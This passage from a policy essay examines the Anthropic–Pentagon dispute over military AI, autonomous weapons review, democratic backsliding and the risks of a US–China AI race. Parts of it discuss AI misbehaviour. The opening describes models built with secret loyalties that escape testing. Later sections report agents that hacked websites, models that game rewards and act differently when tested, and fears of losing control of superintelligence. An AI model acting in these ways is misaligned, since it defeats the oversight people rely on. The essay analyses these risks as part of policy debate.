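- The people who build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which tests would miss and which would show itself only after the military had deployed them.
- A few officials or executives could keep for themselves models that far outperform everyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and build up power until they were able to take over.

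Surveillance has needed large numbers of people too. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists. Any of the agents could have refused to take part or told a journalist. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, made the programme public. A few people with a good model could now keep the same files.

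This worry conflicts with the demand for reliability. A drone army that obeyed every order perfectly would satisfy Amodei's February objection, but it would make a coup easier because no unit would hesitate to fire on a crowd. If models improve as he expects, the reliability objection he gave the department will weaken and the reason in his essay will grow stronger. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose remedies that concern control. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse and check systems for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the strongest models, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A democracy that reserved the best model for its armed forces would go against their advice to share access.

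One weakness of the argument is that it assumes AI well beyond current models and more robots than any government owns. Another is that a supplier's refusal keeps only its own model out of a drone army. Refusal also offers no protection against the second route to a coup, in which the supplier is the threat.

### How far democracies have weakened

The coup argument would matter less if the governments receiving these models were secure democracies. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The share of the world's population living in such countries rose from 9% to 41% over the same period. Democracy Without Borders lists Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the ten countries that joined the group in 2025.

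The change in the United States was especially large. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1, combining the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the American score fell by 24% in one year, taking the country from 20th to 51st of 179. Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years, although they found its elections largely unaffected so far.

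The index depends on expert judgement, and one year is a short period. Even so, the detail is a problem for Amodei's proposal, which relies partly on Congress to oversee autonomous weapons. The legislature's ability to constrain the president declined more than any other part of American democracy, and its score fell by a third to its lowest point in over 100 years.

The same figures count against part of the coup argument. All 44 governments moved towards autocracy while they still depended on human soldiers, police and officials, so the need for human cooperation has not prevented gradual decline. That need may be a stronger check on a sudden seizure of power, when someone has to order troops to shoot. The data give good reason to worry about who will hold these tools in ten years' time, but they provide little evidence about whether autonomous weapons would make a turn to autocracy more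 likely.

### How a condition reaches the user

Anthropic has three ways to stop people from using Claude for something it forbids, and the court found that they are much weaker in the military version.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic tailors the model to national security users |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene |
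| Contract | Users agree to Anthropic's general usage policy | Users agree to a shorter list of limits, which includes the two exceptions |

Anthropic cannot enforce the contract technically because it cannot see how the model is used after delivery. Access to the network would not solve the problem. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes a memo to staff in which Amodei explained that a model doesn't "know" whether a person is in the loop or where the data came from. A request to rank twenty vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will read the answer or a drone will act on it. A file of messages may not show whether the senders are Americans or whether they agreed to share the messages.

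Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, argues that only brakes built into the model itself would be reliable. Such brakes could catch a user who stated a forbidden purpose, but they would probably miss one who divided the work into innocent-looking steps.

The negotiators also discussed keeping Claude in data centres and out of the weapons themselves, according to Hvylya's *A gradient, not a wall*, which relays reporting by The Atlantic. Anthropic rejected this because a model in a data centre can direct drones over a network, so the boundary was "less a wall and more of a gradient". OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement within hours.

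With so little technical control, the wording of the contract matters a great deal. According to The Decoder, the department's earlier drafts qualified its promises with phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let the department decide when the promises applied. OpenAI's amended contract, which Privacy International quotes, has a similar qualifier. It bars the "intentional" use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance, so an agency might argue that the ban does not cover Americans caught up in a foreign search. Outsiders can seldom check such terms. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, many of them heavily redacted.

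A supplier that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask them, or wait for someone to report a breach. Asking can count against the supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, listed among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court found that this referred to a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, and that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection. Asking for permission in real time would also be impossible while a missile was in the air. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time for permission to depart from a condition, which he described as an "approval role" in military operations.

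The contract can still influence officials who intend to keep to it, and it gives a conscientious officer or an inspector a text to cite. It would do nothing to stop a president and a few loyal commanders who decided to break the law. Contract terms are therefore weakest in the situation the coup argument is about. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, explains that the courts have since split over the penalties the government imposed on Anthropic for insisting on such terms.

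### Is the line on weapons only a matter of timing?

Wittes reads the refusal on autonomous weapons as "not a point of principle", because Amodei wants to help develop them. He also suspects that the dispute is hypothetical for now, because the military doesn't use such weapons without a person in the loop and he doubts that they would pass legal review.

Michael thinks the future cases are what matter. According to The Republic, he told reporters that the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that would put American weapons in space, and that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy. Such a system takes years to build, and the department would be taking a real risk if it designed it around a model whose maker might still refuse its use at the end.

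Wittes is right about the February statement, but a refusal based on timing can still be worth making. If an army fields a weapon two years before it can tell a soldier from a farmer, waiting would have saved the farmers it kills in those two years. Regulators keep new drugs and aircraft off the market until tests show that they are safe, and few people would call that unprincipled. The main weakness in Anthropic's position is that the company has published no standard for when its objection would end.

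Other supporters of the line do object on principle. *Catholic Moral Theologians Urge Federal Court To Support 'Clear Boundaries'* (Payne) reports on a court filing in support of Anthropic, in which theologians argue that autonomous weapons "obscure human agency" and move responsibility from people to machines. That objection would apply even to a weapon that never missed. Amodei's worry about how few people could control such weapons would also remain if the technology improved, and Anthropic's position would be stronger if its condition included that worry.

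Golden Dome shows that the condition may be too broad. Interceptors attack missiles, often with no time for a person to decide, and nobody could use them to police a crowd. The difficulty of recognising civilians and the fear of a coup are therefore weak objections to them, although falling debris can kill people and a false alarm between nuclear powers would be dangerous. Wittes asks whether Anthropic would really object to more fully autonomous defences against drones and missiles, and the company would give up little by exempting them.

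### Should the limits protect only Americans?

The surveillance condition protects only Americans. Dorsey and colleagues call Anthropic's limits "quite minimal" partly for this reason. Privacy International points out that AI companies sell to consumers worldwide, and that a privacy policy excluding foreign customers would look absurd. Irion traces the distinction to American constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment limits domestic surveillance, while Section 702 and a presidential order allow agencies to intercept foreigners' communications abroad.

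The distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance can be justified without giving citizenship any moral weight. A government can arrest its own citizens, take away their jobs and rig the elections that could remove it. Foreign agencies usually have much less power over them. If the danger is that a democracy becomes a dictatorship, surveillance of its own people poses a special threat.

This justifies a stricter rule at home, but surveillance abroad can also do harm. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, said that "we kill people based on metadata", which Just Security reads as a reference to drone strikes. A person in a country where the United States carries out such strikes may have more to fear from American analysts than most Americans do. Amodei's principles are also broader than his contract. He argues that large-scale surveillance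 with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, and he makes no exception for foreign victims.

Anthropic could support foreign intelligence and still refuse to help monitor whole foreign populations, since spying on a general differs from profiling everyone in the general's city. The February statement doesn't make that distinction, but a coalition of democracies would need it. Under the present terms, Claude could help the American military profile the citizens of allies that the military is supposed to defend. Irion wants the European Union to insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as it does Americans'.

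## The case for allowing any lawful military use

The Department of War holds that only the law should limit how it uses the AI models it buys. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this official in a memorandum of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the term cannot restrict any use the law permits.

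### Hegseth's memorandum

The instruction appears under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". At the Pentagon that phrase had meant testing, oversight and monitoring, but Hegseth wrote about political content and contract terms. He barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that distorts their answers, and said the department must use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military work. He also told the department's AI office to bring all its existing AI guidance into line. He neither mentioned nor repealed Directive 3000.09, the main policy on autonomous weapons.

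Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth launched seven projects, each under a single leader who must show progress every month. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways to fight with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. The other four cover simulation, deterrence, the GenAI.mil portal and agents for office work. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

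He argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not quite do what people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, takes a similar view. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that he has complained that the department has historically made too little use of AI. They warn that competition can wear down an institution's patience for careful evaluation.

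### Who answers for a war

The main argument for the "any lawful use" term is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a war, and a court martial can try an officer, but the public does not elect an AI company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of President Trump's first administration, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the Anthropic cases.

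The argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two conditions are good. If suppliers may set conditions, a company with large sales in China could refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan. People who like Anthropic's limits might object to that refusal, and their best objection would be that elected governments should make such decisions.

But Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business. A company that sells nothing to the military restricts it more than one that sells a model with two exceptions, so the complaint must be about dependence, not about private firms ever limiting what a government can do. If a company refuses at the outset, the department can buy elsewhere, but if a dispute over terms arises after two years of use, the department has already built plans around the product. This argument fits the Anthropic case imperfectly, because the two limits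 had been in the company's terms from the start and the department asked to change them.

Accountability also depends on people finding out what their government does. Voters cannot punish misuse that stays classified, and the contracts are only partly public. The chain of command can discipline soldiers who break the rules, but it is less able to restrain leaders who want them broken.

### Planning around a supplier

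Commanders have a practical objection to conditions. A staff might spend a year building an air defence plan around a model, then learn in a crisis that the supplier interprets the contract differently. Thayer's institute argues that a supplier who can withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Michael made the same complaint about what he called Anthropic's "approval role" and about Golden Dome, the planned missile shield.

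President Trump acted on this worry in June 2026 with NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that bars companies from disabling or altering AI systems in military use without approval. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the result as closer collaboration with AI companies as long as they comply with Pentagon demands.

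There was little danger of Anthropic suddenly shutting down its model, since the company could not reach it once it was on a classified network. But Hegseth's 30-day rule makes the department more dependent on its suppliers. The department could keep running an old copy of a model even if its maker objected, but to have the newest version it needs a new delivery every few months, and a supplier can refuse the next one.

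Buying from several companies reduces that risk, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to do so. The department has since moved most of its classified work to other suppliers, so although it lost time and a product it liked when Anthropic refused, it still has frontier AI. A supplier can veto uses of its own model only. If every leading laboratory adopted the same condition, elected leaders would have no frontier model for the use it barred, and Thayer's argument would be much stronger.

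### Rivals without such limits

Trump's memorandum also asserts that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* provides some evidence for this. It describes the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses AI to find, choose and attack targets without a radio link. The claim that the drone is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But autonomy has a clear military advantage, since an army whose drones need an operator's approval for every attack will lose many of them to jamming.

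This is a good reason to develop comparable weapons, but it doesn't justify dropping every limit on them. The United States already fights under rules that some of its enemies ignore. The argument also doesn't justify domestic surveillance, because the Chinese government's monitoring of its own citizens gives the Pentagon no military reason to monitor Americans.

### What an autonomous weapon has to pass

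Supporters of "any lawful use" can point out that the law and Department of Defense rules require far more than a contract clause would. Suppose the Army wants a munition that searches an area for any tank of a certain model and attacks without human approval. Under the department's Directive 3000.09, the munition would go through the following steps.

1. **Classification.** Officials decide whether the weapon needs senior review. They can exempt weapons whose operator picks the target. They can also exempt supervised defences that shoot at incoming missiles or drones to protect bases, ships and vehicles, as well as systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The tank hunter qualifies for none of these exemptions.
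2. **Approval to develop it.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the munition will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. They also check how it accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target.
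3. **Testing.** Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They look for behaviour that nobody expected, and they test again when the software changes.
4. **Legal review.** Lawyers start before development and finish before the weapon reaches troops. They check it against American and international law, above all the law of armed conflict.
5. **Approval to field it.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check what the tests showed. Operators must understand the weapon and be able to deactivate it, and engineers must be able to correct bad behaviour quickly.
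6. **Use.** Commanders may use it only as approved. If someone substantially changes its algorithms, targets or setting, both approvals have to happen again.

The most relevant rules in the law of armed conflict require attackers to aim only at military targets, to hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on people, so a commander who sent the tank hunter into a crowded town could not blame the software.

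The least precise part of the process is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the government deliberately keeps flexible. Just Security describes a case that the directive doesn't settle. A brigade sends a drone swarm to destroy a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a target that a person chose.

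Officials sometimes describe stricter human control than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The directive has no such rule, so the tank hunter could attack with nobody in the loop if it passed both reviews.

There is little public evidence of how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one, which the outlet took to mean that either nobody had proposed a weapon requiring review or the department had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department stayed quiet about the reviews after updating the directive in 2023, so it may have held some without disclosing them.

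### Whether the directive changed in 2026

NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. By early December the department had not published the update, and the January 2023 version was still official.

The department can change its policies without telling the public, as it did in April 2026 when it revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reporters saw the document and wrote, in a story carried by NDTV, that it anticipates systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

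Congress would probably hear of a change to the directive before the public did. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and a later one requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Lawmakers can object to a change, but the law doesn't give them a vote on it. In June, for example, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update and asked how the department would handle them if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

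### A rule its own department can rewrite

The main weakness of leaving everything to existing law is that the department can change some of the rules that limit it. The law of armed conflict binds it from outside, but the senior reviews come from a directive that the department itself wrote. The deputy secretary can already waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need, though the directive's testing rules would still apply.

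Hegseth's memorandum may have opened another way to avoid the reviews. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute, and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. There is no public sign that the board has waived the reviews. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and is also one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

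Hegseth has already shortened other checks. In September he told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, and told the services not to repeat safety reviews unless something material had changed (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). There is a good case for this, because enemy drones can kill soldiers during a long review, but it also shows how quickly one official can change how much checking a weapon gets.

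He is also building an organisation that will want large numbers of autonomous weapons. Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September, is due to start operating by October 2027. Creating it requires an act of Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), but the project's leaders wrote that without one, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

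Supporters of the department could answer that every executive rule has this weakness, and that a company can rewrite its usage policy just as easily. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for these reviews, finds more continuity than change in NSPM-11 in his assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, and thinks an update to the directive makes sense. But he is unsure whether officials will follow what they write, since a system of human accountability works only if the people running it respect institutional checks.

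### Lawful and still unsafe

A weapon can comply with the law and still be dangerous to use. The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate. If an autonomous drone mistakes an American truck for an enemy one, it may kill American soldiers without anyone breaking that law. The directive covers such accidents and calls for failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels", but doesn't define those levels. Some vagueness is reasonable, because any weapon in use will sometimes hit the wrong thing. But it leaves the department to decide how much risk is acceptable, under a secretary who has said that delay is the greater danger.

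Most current military uses of frontier AI get less scrutiny than the tank hunter would, because the directive covers only weapons. Only the law and the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets from 2021, which are guidance, apply to a model that ranks targets. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of them said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the department accepted the auditors' recommendations.

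Also, in practice, the department's own lawyers are the first to interpret what counts as "lawful", and they work on programmes that courts rarely see. On surveillance, NSPM-11 bans only what is already unlawful, so it does not restrict lawful purchases of Americans' data.

A supplier often knows better than the buyer where its model fails, and it can act on that knowledge by setting conditions on use. It could instead give its test results to the officials who review weapons and let them decide, much as a missile's maker states the conditions in which the missile works. That would address much of Anthropic's worry about reliability without giving the company a veto, provided that the officials read the results and were free to reject a use.

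### Leaving the gaps to Congress

The better reply from the department's side is that legislatures should close these gaps. A statute would bind every supplier and every future secretary, whereas Anthropic's conditions bound only Anthropic's model. Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argue that the power to set these limits belongs with Congress, which should write the revised weapons rules into law.

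Congress has begun to legislate. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June as part of the annual defence bill. It would write the directive's reviews into law and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the department would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The text would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

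The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. Both chambers were still negotiating a final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* appeared. The Senate rules may have better prospects next year, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill they are based on, is in line to chair the Senate committee (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). Enforcement of the Senate text would depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

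The reply is persuasive about who should make the rules, but less persuasive about what a supplier should do before those rules exist. Until Congress acts, either a company or the department that wants to use the weapon will set the limit. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by promising to drop its weapons condition once a statute required independent testing and outside oversight.

Both sides might dislike what Congress decides. The Senate text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. If both sides deferred to Congress, a company would have to accept such provisions and the department would have to accept limits it could no longer waive.

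## The case against an AI arms race

Congress can write rules for American forces but not for China's. Amodei and the Department of War both assume that the two countries are in a contest, but disagree about how the United States should conduct it. Other critics think the contest itself is the greater danger. Some fear that nobody will control the system that wins it, and others fear that trying to win will start a war.

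### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, answered Amodei's first essay in the month it appeared. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a "suicide race" lose heavily as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the entente strategy would start a suicide race because companies will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it.

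Amodei wants the coalition to scale up quickly. Tegmark thinks this virtually guarantees that China will do the same and that both sides will cut corners on safety. He expects the country that finishes first to end up with a system it can't control.

Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns the weakness of existing methods. Companies mainly train models not to produce harmful text, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and in 2024 research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejects commercial secrecy as a reason not to publish one, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner had a plan that worked.

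Some events since then support him. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards they learned to seek in training. The paper adds that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so good test results are less reassuring than they look. But an agent that can hack a website is still far from being able to take power from a government.

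Warnings now also come from people who build the models. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. Wang argued from scale and offered no new evidence. His own company shows how hard it is to act on such fears. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

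Amodei and Tegmark agree that people could lose control of AI. Amodei expects careful developers to prevent this, and he believes that autocracies would keep developing AI if democracies stopped. Tegmark responds with a policy that each country could adopt alone. Governments would allow any "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that serves specific goals, if it met national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. They would not allow AGI until its makers could show quantitatively that it was safe. Regulators already require this of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, because no government wants its own companies to build something it cannot control. He expects both countries would then press others to follow.

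Tegmark's policy would leave most current military AI alone. He counts it as tool AI because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons, so a government could still buy a model to read intelligence reports. But the line between tools and AGI is hard to draw, because a frontier model is general by design and a company could arrive at AGI by steadily improving a coding product. A government that expected AGI to decide the military balance would also have a strong reason to call its own project a tool.

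### Why the reasons for racing count against it

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in reply that a race would be self-defeating on its supporters' own assumptions. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

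The most immediate danger of an arms race is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. It might judge that a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack, would not provoke nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, and none of them strengthens the case for racing.

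- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret. But a rival could notice the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

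If spies can steal the model, the United States loses its lead, but securing the model against theft gives China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about control. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But the faster AI improved, the less time engineers would have to develop ways of controlling it. Success would also be dangerous at home, because whoever ran the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

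It is uncertain how likely an attack would be. Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt, partly because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and partly because it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry about less dramatic routes to war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might both expect to win. A state falling behind might also hand nuclear launch decisions to software, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

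The argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects a sudden and overwhelming advantage. It is much weaker against a defence ministry that wants better software than its rival's. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Most of what the Pentagon now buys falls under the pursuit of a general lead, but Amodei's "country of geniuses" does not.

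### Could a halt hold?

The standard reply, which Amodei also gives, is that nobody could enforce a halt. On that view each side does best by cheating whatever the other side does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a "trust dilemma" instead, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and would race only if it expected the other to. The table shows what one state gets in each case, using their illustrative numbers. (They printed the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which contradicts their own description.)

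| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival is holding back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

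But the result depends heavily on the score of 0 for being at a rival's mercy, which by their own assumptions is about the worst outcome for a state. If that outcome scores −100 instead, the state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If a race between both sides is nearly as bad, at −90, the figure falls to about 56%. Amodei and his critics therefore disagree largely about how dangerous a race is compared with coming second.

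Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

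Katzke and Futerman, drawing on two political scientists, argue that arms control usually fails because inspections reveal either too little to reassure the other side or so much that they expose military secrets. They concede that this rules out a general AI treaty, since military and civilian uses look alike. But they think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check, because building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see and ordinary economies do not yet depend on.

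That claim looks weaker now that companies build enormous data centres to serve paying customers, because a superintelligence project could look like work on the next product. Katzke and Futerman also admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a ban harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. A verified pause of some years seems more realistic than a permanent ban.

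### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that fear might restrain governments that do not trust each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is the executive who now warns about control. They reject the bid for dominance that Amodei's first essay describes because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

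It would work roughly as follows.

1. Each country watches the other's AI projects, by spying and, if possible, through agreed inspections.
2. Each makes clear what it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.
3. If a country sees its rival cross that line, it begins with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. If that fails, it moves to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.
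4. Since both countries expect this, neither starts a recursion.

MAIM threatens to destroy an AI project before it succeeds, rather than threatening retaliation after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is less convincing now, because the United States and Iran were at war five months after the paper was published. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily and most laboratories have poor security.

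David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it is too hard to tell when a country is crossing the line that would justify an attack on its AI projects. A recursion, in which AI speeds up its own development, might finish before a rival noticed. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, so foreign spies would do worse. Jason Ross Arnold raises the same problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

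Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI projects. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises he has seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotage each other's projects, and both keep going.

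Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that the threat of sabotage may give a country no reason to stop. It would lose its programme by stopping, and the worst a rival's sabotage could do is the same, so it may as well continue. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

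Better defences could make matters worse, because if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles could stop them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls this situation dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like an escalation. But the defences that protect a laboratory from sabotage also protect it from theft, so following that advice could leave the strongest models easier to steal.

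Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would bring spying, miscalculation and the temptation to strike first, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. A country determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

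This argument gives good reason to expect that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other, but less reason to expect the result to be stable. It is clear whether the American power grid is working, but nobody can say on which day a laboratory's research becomes fully automated. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. That line would be easier to monitor, but it would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI.

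### Good states and bad states

A political objection applies even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Dividing the world into democracies that deserve the best AI and autocracies that don't can end up justifying whatever one country's armed forces do. In practice, "arming the democracies" has mostly meant supplying the Pentagon, and nobody can tell from the label how the Pentagon uses what it gets. American democracy does not help someone whose house an American strike destroys by mistake.

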